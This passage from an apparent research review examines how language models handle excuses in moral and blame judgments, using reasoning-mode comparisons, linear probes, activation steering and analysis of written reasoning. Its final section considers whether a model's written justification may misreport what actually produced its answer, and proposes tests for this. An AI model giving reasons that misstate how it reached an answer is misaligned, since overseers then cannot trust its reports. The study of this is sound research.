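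Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the models have a stable commitment to fair procedure, and that training on human ratings can't fully explain it, partly because the gap grows with reasoning. But the growing gap may not count against training as the explanation, because developers train models' reasoning as well as their answers, and a preference that came from training could easily become stronger when a model reasons for longer. "Stable" is also a little too strong. When the researchers asked each question in its own conversation, the share of random choices fell from 83% to 64%, a much larger change than reasoning mode made. In a test with five of the models, renaming the third option from "decide randomly" to "decline to choose" lowered its share from 79% to 59%.

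### Reasoning mode in other moral judgments

Sauter and Schirmer turned reasoning mode on for two of their 22 models. The table shows how much each added detail raised the probability that the model would break a moral rule.

| Added detail | GPT-5.1, off | GPT-5.1, on | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 0.053 | 0.062 | 0.175 | 0.116 |
| Emotional | 0.037 | 0.031 | 0.068 | 0.063 |
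| Relational | 0.047 | 0.033 | 0.061 | 0.051 |

The paper describes the differences as marginal, and five of the six are below 0.015. The exception is Qwen3-8B, which gave a third less weight to a spelled-out benefit with reasoning mode on. Its willingness to break the rule hardly changed in the plain stories (up 0.003) but fell by 0.054 in the stories with the benefit, so it hadn't become stricter in general. This result comes from one small model and one kind of detail, which is too little evidence to expect the same of larger models.

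Madur's May 2026 comparison covers more models. Madur wrote 100 scenarios, including parents who steal food, trolley problems, harmless taboos and policy questions, and put each scenario to five models three times with reasoning mode on and three times with it off. Each time, the model gave a yes-or-no verdict and chose the ethical framework behind it from six labels, such as "utilitarian" (judging by overall results) and "deontological" (judging by duties and rules). Madur then compared each model's most common answers in the two modes. The last column of the table shows the average number of reasoning tokens, the word fragments providers use to measure and bill text.

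| Model | Verdict changed | Framework changed | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% | 2,639 |

Few verdicts changed, but the models differed greatly in how much they reasoned. Claude used 33 tokens, a sentence or two, so its 1% rate of changed verdicts is weak evidence about the effect of longer reasoning. Gemini's reasoning could not be turned off completely, so Madur compared its minimal and low settings.

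The five models agreed with each other about as much with reasoning as without it (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.79 and 0.78, respectively). On the 21 scenarios that had divided the models without reasoning, the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 out of ten to 6.7 with it, though Madur warns that this result wouldn't be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The models had all agreed on the other 79 scenarios without reasoning, but they disagreed on four of them with it.

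In the ten sets of stories that vary only people's circumstances, DeepSeek's verdicts differed within three sets without reasoning mode, and GPT-5.5's and Qwen's each differed within two. With reasoning mode, every model's verdicts differed within exactly one set, which must be the theft of food, since all five models still condemned only the professional. Reasoning removed every difference except the one that matches a difference in need, which is encouraging, though it rests on a single story.

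### Asking the model to consider the excuse

Of the four prompts that Yu and colleagues used, the theory-guided one comes closest to naming the excuse, because it has the model go through the five dimensions before judging anyone. If a model had overlooked the soldier's orders, it would probably find them when it reached voluntariness. The prompt would help less if the model had noticed the orders but given them little weight, because listing things to consider doesn't establish how much each should count.

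The benchmark's headline scores average all four prompts, which hides any difference between them. Even if the theory-guided prompt clearly raised agreement with the experts, the reason could be that it gives the model something close to the checklist in their guidelines. Higher accuracy also wouldn't show whether the model had become more lenient in the right cases or harsher in others.

Posner and Saran's prompts failed to make GPT-4o decide the war crimes appeal as the judges had. The model acknowledged the sympathetic details but set them aside, so it seems to have been applying the principle that appeals should be decided on the law. If so, prompting it to consider the defendant again wouldn't remove that principle. Telling it to think like a judge might not help either if it had learned from written opinions that judges follow the law.

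Some prompts also tell the model how much a detail should count. Sauter and Schirmer wrote six of these for Llama-3.1-8B, one to increase and one to decrease the weight of each of their three kinds of detail. For family ties, the first prompt says that moral obligations are often deeper towards people close to us, and the second tells the model to treat everyone in the story as having equal standing. Following either instruction shows that the model can apply a stated policy, but not how much weight it gives family ties without such an instruction.

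### Compliance or sensitivity

Suppose a researcher adds "Consider any pressure on the person before you answer" to the prompt, and the model's blame for Daniel falls to the level that people assign. The instruction may have made the model take the knife into account, but it may equally have hinted that the researcher wanted a lenient answer.

Jin and colleagues' questions about a rule's purpose mostly replaced InstructGPT's overly strict judgements with overly lenient ones, so the change they produced can mislead. A simulated defence lawyer, tested with Qwen-2.5-7B, did better because it also helped the model tell guilty defendants from acquitted ones.

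A study of blame can make the same check by pairing the instruction with stories that have nothing to excuse. In these invented ratings, models E and F start out the same and both receive the sentence about pressure.

| Story | No instruction | Model E, instructed | Model F, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody threatens Daniel | 6.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| A man threatens to stop greeting him in the street | 5.9 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
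| A man threatens to stab him | 5.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The instruction made model F more sensitive to a serious threat, but not model E. With the instruction in place, the knife lowers F's blame rating by 2.0 compared with the plain story, and the trivial threat of losing a greeting still makes almost no difference. The knife lowers E's rating by only 1.0. E also blames Daniel less than before even when nobody threatens him, and it now treats the trivial threat as a real excuse. If people rate the knife story 3.5, E's rating matches theirs, so someone who tested only that story would wrongly conclude that the instruction had worked perfectly on E.

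The researcher should also try an instruction of the same length that has nothing to do with excuses, such as "Consider what the neighbour does for a living before you answer." Human participants should read the instructions too. If being told to think about pressure also makes people more lenient, comparing an instructed model with uninstructed people would make the gap between them look smaller than it is.

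### Reading an excuse from a model's activations

Researchers can look for the excuse inside the model instead of relying on its answers. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer produces its own activations for every token. Yu and colleagues took the activations from five small open models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters, just before each model wrote "high", "medium", "low" or "no", and tested whether they contained the five dimensions.

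For each dimension and layer, they trained a linear probe, which is a simple formula for predicting a yes-or-no label from a list of numbers:

p = σ(w · z + b)

Here z is the list of activations, w holds one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a probability. For foreknowledge, p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the person knew harm would follow or should have foreseen it. Training adjusts only w and b, not the language model.

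A probe might look more successful than it is if it relies on the word "artillery" tending to appear with orders. To guard against this in the template stories, the researchers trained each probe on seven types of story and tested it on an eighth. They scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on people with and without the feature, so guessing gives 50%.

Probes scored above chance at most middle and later layers. They scored highest on intention and obligation, at nearly 90% in Llama-3.1-8B and the two Qwen models. Scores for foreknowledge were lower, especially in the two smallest models, and those for voluntariness and controllability varied more between models. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near chance. At most layers of the three larger models, the real probes also beat a predictor that used only the words of the story.

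This makes it less likely that these models miss the relevant facts, but it doesn't show that they use those facts when they assign blame. A probe could probably also detect whether Daniel's van was white, which has no bearing on how much he is to blame.

The best probe scores may also be weaker evidence than they seem. Obligation and voluntariness never vary within a template, because each person's role fixes them. A probe could therefore score well on obligation by detecting parents and supervisors, and on voluntariness by detecting subordinates, without detecting duty or constrained choice. The models had also reasoned step by step before answering, so if a model had just written that the soldier acted on purpose, the probe might be detecting that sentence in the activations.

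### Changing the activations along a dimension

To test whether the information affects judgments, Yu and colleagues used each probe to edit the activations. The weights w point in the direction in which the activations change as the probe becomes more confident that, say, the soldier acted freely. The researchers removed the part of this direction that overlapped with the other dimensions and scaled the rest to a length of one, giving a direction v. They then edited the activations just before the answer:

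h′ = h + ηαv

The original activations are h, the strength of the push is α, and η is +1 to strengthen the dimension or −1 to weaken it. If the model originally gives the soldier "medium" blame, pushing towards a free choice should change the answer to "high", and pushing away from it should change it to "low" or "no". A question counted as a success only if both pushes worked. If the original answer was "high" or "no", it could move in only one direction, so only one push had to work.

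A dimension passed at a given layer if the edit succeeded on significantly more than half the questions when compared with each of the unedited model, a push in a random direction, and a push from a probe trained on shuffled labels. Of the 50 combinations of model, dimension and question type, 33 passed at the layer 60% of the way through the model, compared with six at 20% and nine at the final layer.

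Intention and obligation passed in all five models, on both the responsibility and blame questions, at 60% and 80% depth. Voluntariness passed in every model at some intermediate layer, though not always on both questions. Foreknowledge passed on both questions in the Llama models but only on responsibility in the Qwen models. Controllability passed least often, at scattered layers.

The most reliable internal effects concern dimensions that do little to separate a coerced person from a free one, which makes them less useful for studying excuses. Ignorance concerns foreknowledge, orders and threats concern voluntariness, and inability concerns controllability. As the benchmark defines intention, a soldier forced at gunpoint to fire acts as intentionally as one who fires for fun.

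The weak result for controllability doesn't prove that the models ignore inability, since they might represent it in a form that a single direction can't capture. A passing result is also ambiguous. People who act deliberately tend to get harsher labels, so a direction trained to detect intention just before the answer might partly represent the word "high". Removing the overlap with the other dimensions should reduce this problem, but the comparison directions might not detect what remains. A stricter control would also remove whatever predicts the answer.

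Passing the test shows that an edit can move a judgment in the expected direction, but not how much weight the model normally gives an excuse or whether people give it more.

### Steering towards or away from a detail

Sauter and Schirmer built their edit from matched stories. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a plain dilemma and the same dilemma with an added detail, recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, and subtracted one from the other. Much of what the two stories share cancels out, leaving a difference that should represent the detail. They averaged these differences over 106 pairs for each kind of detail, giving more weight to pairs in which the detail had made the model more willing to break the rule:

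s = Σ wᵢ [h(detailᵢ) − h(plainᵢ)] / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the increase in the probability of breaking the rule in pair i, or zero if there was no increase. The researchers then used a method called activation steering, adding α times s to the activations while the model read 32 new dilemmas. They used values of α between −5 and 5 and rescaled the result to the activations' original length.

Steering with positive values of α made the model more willing to break the rule, and negative values made it less willing, for all three kinds of detail. At full strength, steering moved the answers further than the prompts did in five of six comparisons. The exception was the prompt that told the model to disregard consequences. Scores on general tests of knowledge, language and ethics changed by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

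Sauter and Schirmer conclude that steering can raise or lower a model's sensitivity to context. But they measured this by comparing steered stories that included the detail with unsteered plain stories. As a control, they also steered the plain stories, and they fitted a straight line to each set of results. The table shows how much one unit of α changed the probability of breaking the rule.

| Kind of detail | Story with the detail | Plain story |
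|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| Emotional | 0.026 | 0.028 |
| Relational | 0.017 | 0.020 |

Steering moved the plain stories at least as much as the detailed ones. By these lines, consequentialist steering at α = 5 adds about 0.11 to the probability in a story that mentions the benefit and about 0.13 in one that doesn't, so the difference between them shrinks slightly.

So the edit changed how willing the model was to break rules in general, which corresponds to baseline severity in a study of blame. Sauter and Schirmer use the plain stories to show that the edit can stand in for a detail the story leaves out. It doesn't make the model give more weight to a detail that is there. This may be because, when building s, they favoured pairs where the model had moved towards breaking the rule, so the average could easily contain a general push in that direction.

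The lines are averages over 32 dilemmas in one small model, so results for a single story may differ. Still, the comparison is easy to run properly by steering both versions and subtracting one effect from the other. Wang and colleagues came closer to this with their edit for criminal cases, counting both the correct convictions it overturned and the false ones it corrected.

### What the written reasoning reports

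In the kidney study, Hosseini and colleagues also collected written reasoning along with 450 decisions about who should get the kidney, 90 from each of five configurations. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and the two DeepSeek models, they used the reasoning the models wrote before answering. OpenAI doesn't release that text, so GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 instead wrote an explanation for the reader and then answered.

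The models chose the random draw in 83% of the decisions. In 279 of these cases they had rated B highly responsible, and in 97% of those the text acknowledged his responsibility and then cited fairness as the reason to set it aside. Hosseini and colleagues call this a principled refusal. The argument that a responsible patient deserves to lose out was rare. It came up most often in DeepSeek's reasoning, where it was usually rejected.

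Taken at face value, this is the clearest example of a model registering something and then applying another principle. But a keyword search, which the researchers call coarse, did most of the classifying, and the prompt differed from the one in the main experiment. The models also set aside B's responsibility here, and the texts don't explain why his ignorance lowered the ratings of that responsibility so much.

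The reason a model writes down may not be what produced its answer. A model could favour the random draw from the start and then write the justification that usually goes with it. In Madur's results, reasoning mode changed the named framework more often than the verdict in all five models, which shows that a model's justification can change while its answer stays the same.

Madur also compared the framework each model named with the vocabulary of its reasoning. The two matched at least 90% of the time for DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen, 58% for GPT-5.5 and 24% for Claude. Claude's low figure is very weak evidence that it misreports its reasons, because only 25 of its 286 texts contained any of the keywords. A high match doesn't prove honesty either, since the label and the reasoning could agree while both have little to do with the verdict.

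A better test would be to edit the model's written reasoning. Suppose a model writes that the knife left Daniel no real choice and then gives him a low blame rating. A researcher could delete that sentence, or replace it with one about the weather, and have the model continue. If the rating stays the same, the sentence probably wasn't needed to produce it, although the model could still be responding to the knife in the story. Deleting the knife from the story as well would show whether the knife mattered.

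A model that gives the same rating as people may have reached it differently. In Wu and Dreher's September 2026 study of the doctor and the fraudulent bills, most models ranked his character much as people did but attributed kinder motives to him. Similarly, a prompt might lower a model's blame for the soldier to the human level by leading it to assume that he hated what he was doing, rather than to give more weight to the order. To tell the difference, a researcher could ask the model about the soldier's motives separately, then repeat the test with a story that says he was happy to fire.
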